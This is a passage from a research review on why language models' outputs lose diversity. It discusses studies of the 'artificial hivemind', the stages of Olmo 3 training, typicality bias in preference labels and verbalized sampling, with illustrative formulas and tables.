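In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the evidence with a stricter baseline. They used pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the answers' embeddings and by having a language model label the answers.

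These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the new baseline, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

The new baseline can hide some convergence because it comes from models' answers. If models share a style when they discuss the same topic, that style raises the baseline.

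Counting the ideas avoids part of this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label every metaphor for time in the responses of 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The team therefore rejects the description of two main groups, but the responses are still highly concentrated on one idea. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the team tested, so the example probably overstates how much answers converge in general.

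Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a group of people might choose it almost as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts that were meant to come from people, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The study behind Community Alignment did compare models with people on values and found a much narrower range among the models, but it doesn't identify the cause.

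Researchers also disagree about whether training has removed the missing variety or only made it less likely to appear. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, prompts that asked for something unexpected reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase could be due to chance. The models could therefore express less common ideas more often, but there is no clear evidence that they produced new ones.

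### Training data can narrow outputs before preference training

A model's outputs can lose variety before it is trained on any preference labels. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models with public training data. After the initial training on large amounts of text, the developers fine-tuned these models on example answers, then applied DPO and reinforcement learning. They trained one version, Think, to reason before answering and another, Instruct, to answer directly.

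Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

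Fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both the Think and Instruct versions. Think's examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which may explain why it lost more. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, then trained on examples from more sources and recovered some diversity. AI-written training examples can therefore narrow a model's output even without an AI judge.

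The DPO figures are not clear evidence that AI judges reduce diversity. Instruct lost much more diversity than Think at this stage, and its preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model. But Think had already lost most of its diversity, so it had less left to lose. The two sets of preference data also differed in other ways, such as Instruct's use of conversations with several turns.

Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83.4% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 38% on a programming test. Open-ended tasks have no such check, but quality rose as variety fell. Stories by Think and Instruct beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons but were 63% less diverse.

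Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time, when a finished model writes its answers, can't restore the diversity on their own. Their main evidence is that Think's answers stayed just as similar when they prevented it from reasoning first. Preventing it from reasoning is only one possible change, and the results from reworded prompts suggest that others can help.

Fine-tuning can also increase variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question would match. Before this training, answers from three of the four models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. After about 3,000 examples, every model's typical match rate was within 10% of the human rate on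 every survey.

This shows that low diversity is avoidable in language models. It doesn't show that the models' opinions matched people's, because a model that reverses people's 60/40 split between two answers still gives answers exactly as varied as theirs. The models were also trained on individual survey answers, not on preference labels for longer texts.

Specific training texts can explain why a model repeats a particular idea. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. If several developers train on the same texts, or on texts written by the same models, their models may repeat the same ideas.

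### Optimisation and a taste for familiar text

Optimisation can remove variety even if the labels record people's opinions perfectly, and preference collapse is the extreme case. The effect seems to depend on the task. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less diverse but had no meaningful effect on diversity when models followed general instructions. The choice of training pairs also matters. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same candidate answers and reward model but paired the candidates differently, and the trained model's answers were much more varied.

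Human labels may themselves reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" plays a central role in the loss of diversity. Skobelev and colleagues describe the evidence as a tendency to prefer answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

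The earlier formula for the tuned model shows how optimisation can magnify a slight bias of this kind. Suppose each answer's reward includes a bonus of α log π_ref(y), which is higher for text that the reference model is more likely to write. If r(y) is the rest of the reward, the tuned model becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r(y)/β)

If the reference model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, annotators with α = 0.5 would choose the more familiar one 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the exponent on π_ref is 6, so the tuned model would give the familiar answer 92% of the time.

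Infinity-Chat offers some indirect support. People's average preferences correlated more strongly with the probabilities a small Llama model assigned to the answers than with GPT-4o's explicit judgments. But higher-probability answers may also be clearer or more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that people preferred them because they were familiar.

If typicality bias is a major cause of lost variety, replacing AI judges with people won't restore it by itself. AI judges could have the same bias or a stronger one, since earlier work cited by Schaeffer and colleagues found that they prefer text similar to their own. None of this research compares how strong the bias is in human and AI labels on the same pairs.

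*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training: asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a version of this for character names, in which models wrote stories with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. Across 20 models, the chance that two characters shared a name fell by 89% on average. Names are a narrow test, but the result suggests that a model can retain alternatives after training that it rarely uses by default.

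### Why similar answers don't reveal which labels a model learned from

Different training histories can produce almost identical outputs. Suppose people prefer view A to view B by 60/40, and a model starts out expressing each view half the time:

| Training | Share of answers that express A |
|---|---|
| One random person's label per pair, β = 0.1 | 98.3% |
| Labels from a large human majority vote | 100% |
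| An AI judge that always picks A | 100% |
| Example answers that always express A, with no preference labels | 100% |

The table assumes that training reaches the best solution in each case. Someone who sampled 50 answers from the first model, as many as Jiang and colleagues took per prompt, would have a 42% chance of getting no B answers. In that case, the outputs would look the same as those of the other three models, although only one of the four learned from an AI judge.

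Similarity between companies' models is also hard to trace to AI judges. If several developers used the same AI judge, their models might well converge, but they might also converge because they trained on the same websites, imitated the same stronger model or hired annotators with similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by AI-written text as possible causes and leave the question open, partly because companies don't publish the details of their training.

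The direction in which a model's outputs change would be more informative than how similar the outputs are. Four of the five judges that Soumik tested chose markdown more often than people did. If such judges affect outputs, a model trained on their labels should use more markdown than the same model trained on human labels for the same pairs. The same test could track which side a model takes on disputed questions. Researchers can use public checkpoints, such as Olmo 3's, to compare a model before and after preference training, but they still need a matching model trained on human labels to attribute a change to the judge.
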